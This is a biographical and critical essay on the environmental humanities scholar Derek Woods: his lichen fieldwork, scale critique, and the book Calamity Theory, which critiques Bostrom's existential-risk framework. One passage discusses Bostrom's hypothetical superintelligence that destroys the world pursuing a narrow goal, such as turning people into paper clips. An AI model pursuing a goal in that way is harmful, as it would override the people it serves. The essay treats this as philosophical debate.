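# Derek Woods: career, research and the writing of Calamity Theory

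## From forestry to a doctorate in English, and the study of ecotechnology (to 2020)

Derek Woods is a scholar of environmental media at McMaster University in Canada. He trained in forest science and English literature, and studies how scientists, engineers, novelists and film-makers have come to imagine ecosystems as things people can build. He figures in debates on existential risk because of *Calamity Theory* (2021), a critical book on the subject that he wrote with the literary scholar Joshua Schuster.

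In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. Existential risks are global and allow no recovery. He put moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity in a lesser class, global but "endurable", though he added that endurable did not mean acceptable.

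Woods comes from the environmental humanities, a field that focuses on those lesser risks and studies environmental questions with the methods of literature, philosophy, history and media studies. Ursula Heise's *The Routledge Companion to the Environmental Humanities* devotes one part to posthumanism and another to the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity reshapes the whole Earth. Woods has worked on both. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, he said that people in his field constantly deal with apocalypse, with anxiety about extinction and fantasies of the world's end, and that he regards existential risk as one version of it. Bostrom and his supporters could fairly reply that a fear with a long literary history can still be correct.

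### Forest science, logging and a lichen

Woods took an honours BA in English and forest science at the University of British Columbia (UBC), then an MA in English there, according to McMaster University's profile, *Derek Woods*. An interest in environmentalism had led him to forestry, and he worked for logging companies around Williams Lake, in the province's interior. He had thought of going into the sciences but changed course because they did not suit the writing he wanted to do, which was "more qualitative, more philosophical". He gave this reason in Below the Radar's *Ecosystems and the Cultural Imaginary*, a podcast episode released on 4 November 2020 but recorded before he started teaching at UBC.

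He still did fieldwork while he was a master's student working on environmental writing, helping the lichenologist Trevor Goward, curator of lichens at UBC, on several projects. One became his first publication, *Batwing vinyl (Leptogium platynum)* (Goward and Woods, 2011), which assessed a leafy, rock-dwelling lichen for the committee that advises the Canadian government on species at risk.

A lichen is a fungus living in partnership with an alga or, as here, a cyanobacterium. This one needs seeping water, good light and rock that is not too acid, and its spores can start a new lichen only where they meet a suitable strain of the bacterium. Goward led a survey of 40 places in 2009, which found the lichen at three of Canada's seven recorded sites, two of which were new that year. There were 370 individuals on less than nine square metres of rock, 300 of them on a single mountain near Victoria.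 Woods collected a specimen from a sandstone cliff near Ladysmith. Goward and Woods suspected that the lichen had vanished from some sites because of drier summers, encroaching moss and, in one case, nitrogen pollution from pig and poultry farms. The committee listed the species as endangered in May 2011.

Extinction on this scale happens one cliff at a time, for reasons a botanist can observe on site. It is very different from the single global event in Bostrom's definition, and Woods encountered it years before he wrote about the global kind.

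He then moved to Rice University in Houston for a second MA and a PhD in English and critical theory. He held the doctorate by October 2017, when Dartmouth's *Seven Postdocs Join Society of Fellows* (2017) introduced him as a new fellow whose dissertation dealt partly with the influence of cybernetics on ecological science. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, above all through feedback, as in a thermostat. Woods does not see this subject, unusual for an English department, as much of a break from literary study. He pointed out to Below the Radar that Marshall McLuhan and many other media theorists started as literary critics, and said that his literary training helps him even with technologies that have nothing to do with fiction or poetry.

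### Posthumanism against transhumanism

His supervisor at Rice was Cary Wolfe, a theorist of posthumanism, and Woods credits Wolfe's teaching with a distinction he later applied to existential risk. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take people beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Woods associates it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and early Silicon Valley, and he told The Good Robot that transhumanists ultimately dream of separating intelligence from the body. He considers transhumanism an extreme form of humanism because its followers pick out one human trait, usually rationality, and try to multiply it. He also sees in it the old Christian idea of the immortal soul.

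Posthumanism in Wolfe's sense is a critique of the idea that the human is a mind separable from body, animals and surroundings. Thinking of a person as a disembodied intelligence leaves out the relations that made them. Unlike transhumanists, who want to make humans more powerful, posthumanists of Wolfe's kind want to better describe what humans have always been.

The shared prefix causes confusion because Bostrom uses "posthuman" in the transhumanist sense. In his 2002 paper, he uses the name "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", and he counts it as an existential disaster. A reader trained by Wolfe would want to know why that future is a disaster.

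Woods takes the argument about embodiment from N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic who has written on cybernetics and the body. He uses her name as shorthand for largely feminist scholarship in which writers argue that intelligence can't be separated from the body that has it, and that bodies have a race, a gender and a species, and always live among other species. He told The Good Robot that this work is "basically completely absent" from the discussion of existential risk.

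His picture of transhumanism relies on its most extreme ambition. A drug that slowed ageing would also be a transhumanist achievement, and it would leave the patient as embodied as before. The criticism is stronger against plans to move minds into computers, and against any theory that treats intelligence as the thing worth saving, whoever or whatever has it. Bostrom's definition is at least open to the criticism on this second ground, because it refers to "intelligent life" and not specifically to human beings.

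### What Woods means by ecotechnology

Woods was in the Society of Fellows at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire from 2017 to 2020. *Society of Fellows welcomes new postdoctoral researchers* (2017), in the student newspaper *The Dartmouth*, describes the fellowship as a three-year position for people with recent doctorates, who spend the first year mostly on research and also teach in the second and third. While there, Woods worked on turning his dissertation into a book, *What Is Ecotechnology?* He hoped it would be published in 2021, but it is still in progress.

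He needs three meanings of the word to answer the question in his title. The simplest is artificial ecosystems, which range from a sealed glass tank to the Earth's climate. People have altered the climate so much that, on a common view of the Anthropocene, nothing in the biosphere is purely natural any more. Woods asks what "artificial" means at that scale, and what kind of technology a climate could be. These are fair questions, since nobody designed the altered climate or runs it.

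Ecotechnology also means the technical ideas behind ecosystem science. To study these, Woods uses media archaeology, a method from media studies for finding the older machines and concepts that made a later science thinkable. The term covers the portrayal of artificial ecosystems in fiction and film as well, where he finds the abstract worldview of ecologists worked out in settings and plots. According to UBC's profile, *Derek Woods*, the book is meant to examine the distinction between harmful and "symbiotic" technologies, and with it people's visions of what green technology might become.

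#### From superorganism to ecosystem

The history begins in 1935, when the British ecologist Arthur Tansley coined the word "ecosystem". Woods tells the story in Below the Radar as a quarrel over a metaphor. Frederic Clements in the United States, and Jan Smuts and his students in South Africa, thought of a forest as an organism on a larger scale, a superorganism with trees for organs. Tansley objected that the metaphor had gone too far. It made the atmosphere and the weathering of rock into parts of a living body, when they are not alive. His new word put living and non-living things into one system without pretending that the whole was an animal. (The batwing vinyl lichen, which lives or dies by the chemistry of its rock, is a good case for Tansley.)

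Woods thinks the concept of the superorganism never went away. He says it comes back, like "the return of the repressed", in later ideas such as Gaia theory, in which life and its surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth.

Woods objects for a political reason. Smuts, the general and statesman who coined the word "holism", supported racial segregation, and Woods argues that this followed from his view of nature. On that view, a healthy community is a balanced organic whole, so black and white people should live apart. Woods calls Smuts one of the architects of apartheid. This is imprecise, because Smuts lost the 1948 election to the party that made apartheid law, but he had backed segregation for decades, and Woods's argument does not depend on the label. Woods concludes that every ecological concept needs a critique built into it, especially of the politics of race.

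#### The part cybernetics played

Tansley's word is older than cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, so the influence Woods describes must be on how later ecologists used it. Woods follows Hayles and two scholars from feminist science studies, Lily Kay and Evelyn Fox Keller, who showed how deeply cybernetics and information theory had shaped the life sciences, including the idea that DNA is information. He extends their question from organisms and genes to ecosystems and the climate, and he treats cybernetics as part of the background to Earth system science, the study of the planet's air, water, rock and life as one connected system.

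The clearest case is Biosphere 2, a complex of sealed glasshouses in the Arizona desert that contains a rainforest, a savanna and a small ocean with a wave machine. *Biosphere 2, Poetry, and the Anthropocene* describes about four acres above ground, two acres of machinery below, including a "lung", and the eight people who lived shut inside in the early 1990s. Its planners worked from ecological systems theory, which treats an ecosystem as measurable flows of energy and matter, and so as something engineers could try to build. *Boundaries and Frontiers at Biosphere 2* (2017) traces that theory to the late 1950s and to the Odums, brothers who did much to establish ecosystem ecology in America.

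#### Terrarium and terraforming

Woods contrasts the terrarium, a closed ecosystem such as Biosphere 2, with terraforming, which means making or remaking a planet's environment. People who keep a terrarium want closure and balance. Terraforming surrounds a planet with an artificial biosphere that is open to space and to accident, and Woods describes the process as chaotic and dynamic.

He repeatedly finds the two standing in for each other. Biosphere 2 is a sealed structure covering a few acres, which its builders meant as a working model of the Earth. Woods notes how small it is compared with the Earth, a concern that is part of his other main interest, scale critique.

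Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy (1992–1996) is about terraforming, while in his *2312* people live inside asteroids that he calls terraria. Woods makes more use of a stranger example, Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy (1987–1989). Aliens rescue the survivors of a nuclear war, keep them on a living spaceship and plan to return them to Earth on terms that include interbreeding. The theorist Donna Haraway read the books as a defence of mixture against racial purity. Woods likes that Butler never settles whether the humans should resist or go along, but he turns from the organisms to the ship, which is alive and completely sealed, as it has to be to cross space.

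This matters to him because ecological thinkers often say that everything is connected. A sealed ship is still an ecosystem, so connection to everything cannot be what makes something ecological. He has the same reservation about the German media theorist Erich Hörl, whose "general ecology" rests on relations and openness. Woods calls absolute closure a limit case of ecological thought, and in 2020 he was still trying to work out its political implications.

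The films show closed systems in which places are limited and somebody decides who gets them. In *Silent Running* (1972), an astronaut tending the Earth's last plants in orbiting domes decides that the plants matter more than the other people on board. In Bong Joon-ho's *Snowpiercer* (2013), which Woods calls especially important for the project, the last humans circle a frozen Earth on a train, with the rich at the front and the poor at the back. A failed attempt to cool the climate caused the freeze, and the survivors' terrarium is the result of this failed terraforming.

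#### The terraforming issue

Woods developed the other half of the contrast at a workshop in Berlin in June 2019. ICI Berlin's *The Year's Work in Terraforming* (2019) summarises his argument. Jack Williamson coined "terraforming" in a 1942 science-fiction story, "Collision Orbit", to mean making other planets habitable. Commentators on the Anthropocene now write that humans have been unintentionally "terraforming Earth" for generations. Taken literally, the phrase is a tautology, since it means making the Earth Earth-like. Woods treats it as evidence that people first projected a fantasy of planetary engineering on to other worlds and then used it to describe their own.

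A terraformer in a novel has a plan for transforming a planet, whereas the people who warmed the Earth had no such plan. Using the same phrase for both suggests that humanity already controls the Earth and only needs to control it better. On another podcast, Expanding Mind's *Terraforming Earth*, Woods discussed geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), terrariums, science fiction and the design of technologies that exceed human control.

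The workshop material led to *Terraforming* (Pinkus and Woods, 2019), a special issue of the theory journal *diacritics*. Woods edited it with Karen Pinkus, a literary scholar at Cornell University who writes on climate and fuel. The issue includes Woods's article *Terraforming Earth: Climate and Recursivity* (2019). A recursive process takes its own results as its next starting point, much as the fantasy of terraforming returns to the planet where it began.

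By then, Woods had a fairly settled view of technological progress. When Below the Radar asked him about accelerationism, the idea that the way beyond capitalism is to speed it up, he said he was against it. He thought deceleration and degrowth, a planned shrinking of production and consumption, might be possible and even inevitable. He objected on philosophical grounds as much as environmental ones, because accelerationists believe that history has a direction and he does not trust theories of that kind.

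In 2020 he joined UBC as an assistant professor of English, and also taught media history there. He was still writing about fungi, and that December he published *The Fungal Kingdom* (2020) on the site Alienocene. Its author's note lists lectures to the mycological societies of Vancouver and San Francisco and gives the lichen report as his first article. He was also writing a second book, about things too big or too small for the senses to perceive.

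## Scale and the Anthropocene (2014 to 2020)

Woods's concern that the few sealed acres of Biosphere 2 may be a poor guide to a planet comes from an argument he had been making since 2014. He set it out in *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene* (Woods, 2014), published in an issue of the *Minnesota Review* that also had an essay by Schuster. Scale critique is his method of testing ideas and stories for false continuity between scales. He used it to criticize the use of "the human species" as a name for whatever is changing the climate.

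He starts from scale variance, the principle that physical constraints change with size, so that what holds at one scale may fail at another.

### Why a giant would break its legs

Woods takes his examples from biology, ecology and engineering. A simple illustration is the giant's thighbone, from a 1928 essay by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, which the textbook chapter *Getting bigger or smaller* quotes. Haldane imagined two giants from *The Pilgrim's Progress* who were ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man.

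If every length in a body grows by a factor *k*, the cross-section of its bones grows by *k*² and its volume, and so its weight, by *k*³. Each square inch of bone then carries *k* times the load. For Haldane's giants, *k* is 10. Their bones have 100 times the cross-section of a man's but carry 1,000 times the weight (80 to 90 tons), so the load on each square inch is ten times greater. Haldane's figure is that a human thighbone breaks under about ten times a human's weight, so the giants would break their legs at every step. A man of double height would have twice the normal load on his bones, which they could bear.

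Galileo raised the problem of scale at the beginning of his *Two New Sciences*, according to ICI Berlin's introduction to a research programme on the subject. Drawing on the knowledge of craftsmen at the Venetian Arsenal, he concluded that every machine and structure, natural or artificial, has a size it cannot exceed. Gravity matters less as things get smaller, which is why insects can walk on ceilings.

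Scale variance is compatible with the same physics at every size. The load on the giant rises smoothly with height and only the fracture is sudden, so anyone who has the formula can predict the height at which it will occur. Woods's phrase "disjunctures among scales" sounds like a stronger claim, but most of his purposes require only the weaker point that nobody can learn how a large thing behaves just by enlarging a picture of a small one.

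### The smooth zoom in *Powers of Ten*

The designers Charles and Ray Eames made the best-known film about changes of scale, *Powers of Ten* (1977). It opens on two picnickers in a field. The view widens until it takes in the whole universe, then narrows until the nucleus of a carbon atom fills the frame. In *The Cosmic Zoom* (2021), Zachary Horton studies this film and others like it, and argues that they have largely taught people how to think about scale.

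Woods sees the film's smooth zoom as a problem. He treats it as the opposite of scale variance, along with the self-similarity of fractals, shapes whose pattern repeats at every magnification. The film moves from a picnic to the galaxies without a break, as if they lay on a single continuum. ICI Berlin adds that the illusion works because an eye without a body cannot tell whether an object is shrinking or only getting further away, so viewers can come to believe that things themselves scale as easily as their images do.

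A kinder reading is that the Eameses wanted to show how differently things look and behave at each level. In its description of the artwork for the film, the Library of Congress sees a universe of "both continuity and change". Woods moved some way towards this view in a second, longer study, *Epistemic Things in Charles and Ray Eames's Powers of Ten* (2017), which offers two readings. The critical one is that people can only relate to an atom by making it resemble something human. The speculative one is that atoms, cells and other objects beyond the senses leave traces in everyday life and partly make the modern world what it is. On the speculative reading, the film is about something real, even if no one could ever see it that way.

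Horton complains instead that scholars have criticised the film's apparent ideology but never publicly asked what every child wants to know, which is how the Eameses made it. He doesn't single out Woods, but the criticism could also apply to him. The answer would have supported Woods's argument, because the film-makers built the continuity he distrusts from separate images. The Eames Office used 42 large square pictures, each marking a power of ten.

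### From the species to the assemblage

Woods thinks that writers who describe "the human species" as a geological force perform the same zoom, but in words. They begin with a person, who has intentions and makes choices, and enlarge that person to the size of the Earth. Horton quotes Woods asking them, "Is the concept of the human scalable?"

Woods's answer is no. He objects that the enlarged human opposes culture to nature, as one big person facing the planet, and that it "mystifies the causes of climate change" by attributing them all to the human species. Woods would replace the species with "terraforming assemblages" of humans, other species and technical systems. An assemblage, a term he takes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, is a working combination that acts in ways none of its parts does alone.

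On Below the Radar, he gave cows and corn as examples. Feedlot cattle eat corn grown with synthetic fertiliser, which factories make from natural gas, and trucks and refrigerators get the meat to the people who eat it. The warming comes from the whole arrangement, which looks nothing like a person. Woods compared the situation to the opening of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, where humans peer at microbes through microscopes without knowing that Martians are studying them in the same way. He said people like to think of themselves as the ones looking down and fail to recognise themselves in the larger thing.

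The step from bones to the species is the weakest in the argument. Haldane's arithmetic proves that a body can't grow indefinitely without changing shape, which doesn't rule out a species being a cause. A climate scientist could say that "humanity" is only shorthand for the sum of what people and their machines do, without implying that it acts as one giant person. Woods then has to show that the shorthand misleads people about where to look for causes, which requires history more than physics.

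Horton accepts the question and takes it further. He regards the human as unstable in scale, sometimes a fragment of larger bodies and sometimes an environment for smaller ones. He wants to start with scale and ask how "the human" emerges from it. Woods later conceded a similar point in a 2025 lecture, *Scale Critique and the Subject of Technoscience*, saying that scale critics had taken the integrity of the human subject for granted whenever they opposed "the human scale" to everything beyond the senses.

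### Matter and metaphor

Between those dates he applied the idea to other subjects. In *Scale Variance and the Concept of Matter*, Woods (2017) applied it to the new materialists, theorists who see matter as active rather than as dead stuff for people to shape. He argued that evidence of scale variance from the natural sciences, which they had not yet addressed, is incompatible with monism, the view that reality is fundamentally one. One of his main examples is Karen Barad, who denies that the universe comes divided into separate scale domains, ranges of size within which things behave in much the same way.

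The giant's thighbone doesn't help him here, since a monist can accept every number in that example. Gold is a better example. Horton notes that it is yellow in any pile large enough to see, but can be red, purple, orange or green at the scale of nanometres. But a monist can reply that the atoms are the same throughout. Scale variance counts against the view that one description works at every size, but not against the claim that everything consists of the same stuff.

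In *Scale in Ecological Science Writing*, Woods (2019) examined the figures of speech that ecologists use for things too large to see. One, which he named "scala", replaces an object with another at least a degree of magnitude larger or smaller, usually starting from something the senses can perceive. Another, technomorphism, replaces a natural object with a technological one. Descriptions of an ecosystem as a chain, a wheel, an aquarium or a computer network use at least one of these figures. According to Woods, such images helped ecologists move away from the superorganism of Clements and Smuts, though writers keep returning to it.

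He blames synecdoche, the figure in which a part stands for a whole, because it encourages readers to assume that the whole resembles the part. Joshua DiCaglio is equally suspicious of it in *Scale Theory* (2021), a book in which, according to its reviewer S. Scott Graham, he blends rhetoric, philosophy, literary studies and mysticism. Both are a little hard on synecdoche. A captain who calls for all hands does not think that sailors look like hands. (Woods left time for later, in *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene, Part Two* (2022).)

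### Who is responsible?

An assemblage is hard to blame because nobody can sue it or vote it out of office, and some of its members are animals, such as cows. Woods told Below the Radar that "we don't seem to have very much control over" it. An oil company might welcome that view, since it could shift blame away from the company.

In the same 2020 interview, Woods said the biggest problem people have with the Anthropocene concept is that it treats all humans as if they lived on a level playing field. Its critics ask which humans are responsible. They point to the colonists who moved plants and animals between Europe and the Americas, and to the plantation system, which fed into the factory system and so into the burning of fossil fuels on a huge scale. Woods agrees: "It's not like everyone has equal responsibility for that." When his host brought up the role of particular companies, he named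 Exxon.

His two positions are consistent as long as cause and responsibility are separate matters. Cattle help warm the climate but bear no blame for it. A plantation owner or an oil executive may bear a great deal of blame without having caused the warming alone. The idea of the assemblage therefore doesn't show who is to blame, and Woods relies instead on the history of who organised, owned and profited from the system.

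The plantation connects the two arguments. Woods's longer study of *Powers of Ten* cites the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who argues, in ICI Berlin's summary, that scalability is not an ordinary feature of nature. Creating a business that can grow without changing its organisation takes a lot of work and often a violent reduction of diversity. Tsing's model is the colonial sugarcane plantation, which factory owners later imitated. If she is right, smooth scaling is sometimes real, because people have forced it on the world.

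Blame can also be assigned at too small a scale, a mistake that Woods's assemblage at least avoids. Elspeth Probyn's *Scales*, a glossary entry that draws on Woods's 2014 article, discusses the literary critic Timothy Clark's remark that it is not irrational to connect a patio heater in London with the slow flooding of Tuvalu. Probyn grants that the connection may not be irrational but finds it of little help, since embarrassing the owners of heaters doesn't achieve much.

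Woods told Below the Radar that his treatment of the Anthropocene had "changed a bit over time" in the six years since he first published on it, but did not explain how. His emphasis most likely changed. His abstract of the 2014 article mentions neither colonialism nor capitalism, and by 2020 he was writing about both.

### *The Human Planet*

In June 2020 he reviewed *The Human Planet* (2018), a history of the Anthropocene by the scientists Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin. They give colonialism a central place. As many as 76 million people died in the Americas between 1493 and 1650, mostly in epidemics that arrived with the Europeans and coincided with war. Forests grew back over abandoned farmland and took up carbon dioxide, and Lewis and Maslin propose the resulting dip in the atmospheric record as a marker for the start of the epoch. (Geologists had not formally adopted the Anthropocene when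 Woods wrote, and in 2024 their international commission ruled that it did not qualify as a new unit of geological time.)

Woods (2020) liked Lewis and Maslin's book more than most of its kind, though he pointed out that it dates the acceptance of the germ theory of disease several decades too early. He placed the two authors between two other writers. The geographer Kathryn Yusoff objects that when Lewis and Maslin refer to an "exchange" between continents, they hide what she calls "systematic murder". Clive Hamilton, who has written on the Anthropocene as a break in the Earth's history, insists that from the standpoint of the Earth system there are no nations, genders or races, "only humans with more or less power to disturb it". Woods himself holds that "there is no universal human". Hamilton's claim is harder to dismiss than it looks, because it already allows for unequal power. He is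 addressing what happened to the planet rather than Yusoff's question of who did it to whom.

Woods is more uneasy about the language of systems. Lewis and Maslin agree with him that no single entity called humanity is driving the changes. They replace it with human societies, which they describe as "complex adaptive systems composed of many interacting parts", and define the Anthropocene by human effects on how the Earth system "functions". Woods points out that a function implies a goal, as with a machine or an organ in a body. He also doubts that complex systems theory can explain all of human and ecological history without losing anything. These doubts are reasonable, but a complex adaptive system sounds much like an assemblage, and he had described his own to Below the Radar as "agro-industrial" and "cybernetic". He doesn't explain in the review how an assemblage differs from such a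 system.

He also cites the philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas the end of the world came centuries ago. The Aztec and Inca civilisations collapsed in the disaster that Lewis and Maslin describe. That disaster was not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2002 definition, because humanity as a whole survived and kept its potential.

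## Writing Calamity Theory with Joshua Schuster (2018 to 2023)

Schuster came to Bostrom's definition from the study of animals. He told The Good Robot that he had worked on the extinction of animals and humans for about a decade and was trying to read everything on the subject when he "stumbled on to" existential risk. He found that Bostrom had a "remarkably developed understanding of extinction", though one very different from his own, and thought there was a conversation to be had.

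Schuster is a scholar of American poetry at Western University in Ontario, with an earlier degree in philosophy from Nanterre. His CV lists his first talks on extinction in 2011. He then wrote about photographs of the last animals of their kind, about bringing back the bison, and about Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy, whose sealed living ship interests Woods. In June 2018 he gave a paper called "Existential Risk and Environmental Thought" at a conference in Victoria, British Columbia.

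Woods calls Schuster "the first author on this project". Schuster took the lead because of his work on extinction. Along the way, the two began talking about existential risk, and they decided to write a book together because much of Woods's research was heading in the same direction. Woods gave no date for these conversations. Their essays in the same 2014 issue of the *Minnesota Review* are not evidence that they were already working together, since editors often publish writers who don't know each other in the same issue.

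It would be a mistake, then, to credit Woods with every argument in the book. The long treatment of existentialism may be Schuster's work, since he published an essay on death in Heidegger, Foucault and Derrida as early as 1997. A passage on the Earth as something nobody can take apart and rebuild seems more likely to be Woods's, since he edited an issue on terraforming. These are guesses based on their other work, and neither has said who wrote what.

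### A short book with three critiques

The University of Minnesota Press published Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* on 19 October 2021 in Forerunners, its series of short books. The book has 136 pages and is free to read online under a Creative Commons licence. Woods was still at UBC when it came out.

The three critiques in the subtitle correspond to three chapters: "Endgame Philosophy", "Probability and Speculation" and "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk". The conclusion is about "Letter from Utopia", an essay Bostrom wrote in the voice of a happy posthuman. Much of the book is about Bostrom's 2002 definition. Schuster and Woods also draw on the indigenous writer and activist Winona LaDuke, who argues that animal extinction always involves some oppression of people.

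In the second chapter, Schuster and Woods argue that existential risk theorists do not adequately explain the difference between the unlikely and the impossible. They also criticise the philosopher Toby Ord and others for reasoning in the future anterior, the tense of "will have been", by judging the present as if looking back from a catastrophe that has not happened.

### What "existential" means

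Schuster and Woods begin their third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, by complaining that they had seen no interview or essay in which anyone in the field discussed what "existential" means. Bostrom and his colleagues use the word for anything that endangers the whole of human existence, but philosophers have used it differently since the nineteenth century.

Existential philosophers, in the broad sense Schuster and Woods use, start from what it is like to live as a particular, embodied, mortal person. They hold that no outside description can fully capture this. A doctor can tell a man when his heart will probably fail, but the man still has to decide what to do with the news. Martin Heidegger added that people are involved in a world with others before they step back to study it. He called this involvement care, and Schuster and Woods think it is inseparable from people's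 mortality.

Calamity Theory draws on Heidegger, but Woods and Schuster acknowledge his fascism and anti-Semitism, and complain that the human being in his philosophy has no race, sex or parents and doesn't eat. They prefer Simone de Beauvoir, who wrote about living as a woman, and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about living as a black man. They also repeat the theorist María Puig de la Bellacasa's warning that care can oppress people as well as help them.

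On this view, everyone who exists is already at risk, some people far more than others. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing existential risk "makes sense not in the abstract" but only where people face concrete suffering, such as colonialism, racism or poverty. That goes too far, because an astronomer who tracks asteroids reduces a risk to everyone, and does so in a fairly abstract way.

Bostrom could also answer that he never meant the word in Heidegger's sense, since different disciplines can use the same word for unrelated things. Still, the two traditions share a concern with human extinction. In 1843 Kierkegaard imagined human generations passing like leaves in a forest, with oblivion waiting for them, and thought that only faith could make such a life bearable. Thirty years later Nietzsche told a fable about clever beasts who invented knowledge on a distant star and died when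 it cooled. Both wanted to know what a life is worth if the species is going to vanish, whereas Bostrom mostly wants to prevent extinction.

Their claim about the field was probably a little too sweeping even in 2021. Kim Caspar Hecker's Cambridge doctoral thesis in politics, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), had already combined the subject with Heidegger's vocabulary, at least in its title. Thomas Moynihan, who moved from English to history, wrote a book on how people came to have the idea of human extinction. He described the book in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*.

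The philosopher Hilary Greaves later discussed the word "existential" in a footnote to *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She has some sympathy with the objection that many "existential" catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, don't end the existence of anything. She suggests that a flourishing future for humanity might be what ceases to exist. Her point is about existence in the plain sense, so it doesn't answer Schuster and Woods's complaint.

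### A future with nothing to lose

Schuster and Woods use their argument about the word "existential" to criticize Bostrom. They write that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential", and they accuse him of wanting to "de-existentialize the human", which means replacing a precarious, disaster-prone way of life with a reliable and highly intelligent one. If people can only care about things because they can lose them, this would remove whatever was worth saving rather than save humanity from existential risk.

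They find the same irony in the name of his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, since the future he has in mind is no longer human. (The institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years. Its farewell statement blamed "administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on its history.)

Transhumanists often sound like existentialists. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute, polled some informally and found that many had taken up transhumanism in search of a meaningful life. Schuster and Woods think transhumanists have confused existentialism with total control over oneself. They quote Emmanuel Lévinas, who thought that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite, and that an infinite being is a contradiction.

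But few transhumanist proposals would make anyone infinite. A woman who had stopped ageing could still drown, and she would lose more years of life than someone who was ageing normally. Schuster and Woods also compare superintelligence, a hypothetical intelligence far beyond the human in nearly every domain, to a chess program that always wins. They ask whether there is still a game. People still play chess against each other decades after computers surpassed them, and do not seem to find it pointless.

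The criticism is stronger against the idea that humanity *must* become posthuman. Transhumanists promise that individuals will be free to choose their enhancements, and Schuster and Woods quote the promise with suspicion. Bostrom's 2002 classification gives them some reason for it, because he can respect one person's refusal but would have to count everyone's permanent refusal as an existential disaster.

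### Whose values, and whose machine?

Schuster and Woods are more generous about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and call its analyses of the dangers "lengthy and astute". They accept that a superintelligence might rewrite its own code, or ruin the world by pursuing one narrow goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. They call this "a capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program such a thing. But Bostrom needs the goal to be silly, because he is describing a disaster that nobody intended.

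Their more serious objection concerns value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values its makers or users intend. People disagree about values, so even a perfect method would leave open whose values to use. This disagreement is a much bigger obstacle to getting a superintelligence to build a good world than to getting it to leave people alive, because people who disagree about almost everything else would mostly prefer not to die.

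Schuster and Woods add that Bostrom and others overlook how badly human values fit with the interests of other animals. Schuster said on the podcast that this mismatch should be a key place to study the conflicts people fear having with AI. He has a point, since humans are the only species known to have overwhelming technical power over the others, and the others have fared badly as a result.

Greaves argues that human extinction is still special because it would probably destroy far more expected value than the extinction of another species. She says that humans have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species. They are also the only species whose intelligence has produced technologies that greatly raised its numbers and living standards, and the only one with any realistic prospect of settling beyond the Earth. She says this comparison is no reason to belittle conservation.

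Greaves doesn't insist on *Homo sapiens* either. She would accept successors, whether they evolved or people made them, as long as they had the qualities that made humans special. If existential catastrophe had to mean extinction, her best definition would be "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The word "sentient", which Bostrom's version lacks, partly meets an objection from the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook, whom Schuster and Woods cite at length. Colebrook argues that Bostrom wants to preserve an ability, intelligence, rather than a species, and that people have long used supposed differences in intelligence to justify violence. She would presumably also distrust a ranking by capacity for well-being.

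Greaves also mentions philosophers who think the early extinction of humans would be good on balance, because of what people do to other species. The discussion included animals by 2023, though most of the field had other priorities.

The chapter also cites Hubert Dreyfus as an authority. He argued that computers would never reach general intelligence without an existential sense of being in a world. His claim looks much less convincing now that programs with no body can hold a conversation and write working software, though a follower of Dreyfus could answer that neither amounts to general intelligence. Schuster and Woods didn't need his argument anyway, because if he were right, nobody could build a superintelligence and there would be nothing to align.

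Schuster and Woods's argument about access is stronger. Transhumanists say that enhancement should be "widely available", but no new technology has ever reached everyone equally, and Schuster and Woods note that companies with no duty to the public do almost all the near-term work on AI. The poor usually get a technology later, but the first people to have superintelligence or greatly extended lives might gain a permanent lead.

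Schuster and Woods acknowledge that Bostrom had already warned that whoever first built a superintelligence might dominate the world. Greaves includes permanent totalitarian rule among her examples of existential catastrophe. Schuster and Woods add that such dominance could arise through ordinary commerce, without anyone seizing power.

The two sides disagree more about what to do. Bostrom and others have suggested pervasive surveillance, perhaps under a benevolent authoritarian government, to stop anyone bent on destroying the world. Schuster and Woods doubt that surveillance would catch everyone and expect it to create new existential risks. They would rather convince people to share the planet, possibly under some kind of planetary government. But persuasion could also miss someone, and one person with an engineered virus could be enough to cause a catastrophe. They admit that existential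 thought alone "will not stop natural or human-made catastrophes".

### Remaking the human from the left

Schuster and Woods challenge Ray Brassier as well as Bostrom. Brassier wants to remake human beings for the sake of equality. He calls this Prometheanism, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind, and contrasts his left-wing version with Bostrom's right-wing one. Including Brassier makes their task harder, since critics on the left could easily dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher for rich technologists.

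Brassier's opponents say that human life depends on a "fragile equilibrium" between what people are given (including birth, suffering and death) and what they make of it. He asks what is reasonable about accepting those things as given. People already rely on microbes, tools and language, so there was never a pure human condition for technology to spoil. If nothing sacred separates the given from the made, people may change the given, and should do so rationally and for everyone's benefit.

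Schuster and Woods concede much of this. They don't think nature should be left exactly as it is, and they ask whether they are just being nostalgic. One of their replies is that Brassier, as a nihilist, believes the universe has no purpose, so he can't claim that reason obliges people to improve themselves. At best, this leaves the two sides even, since a purposeless universe doesn't oblige anyone to stay the same either, and Brassier only has to show that change is permissible.

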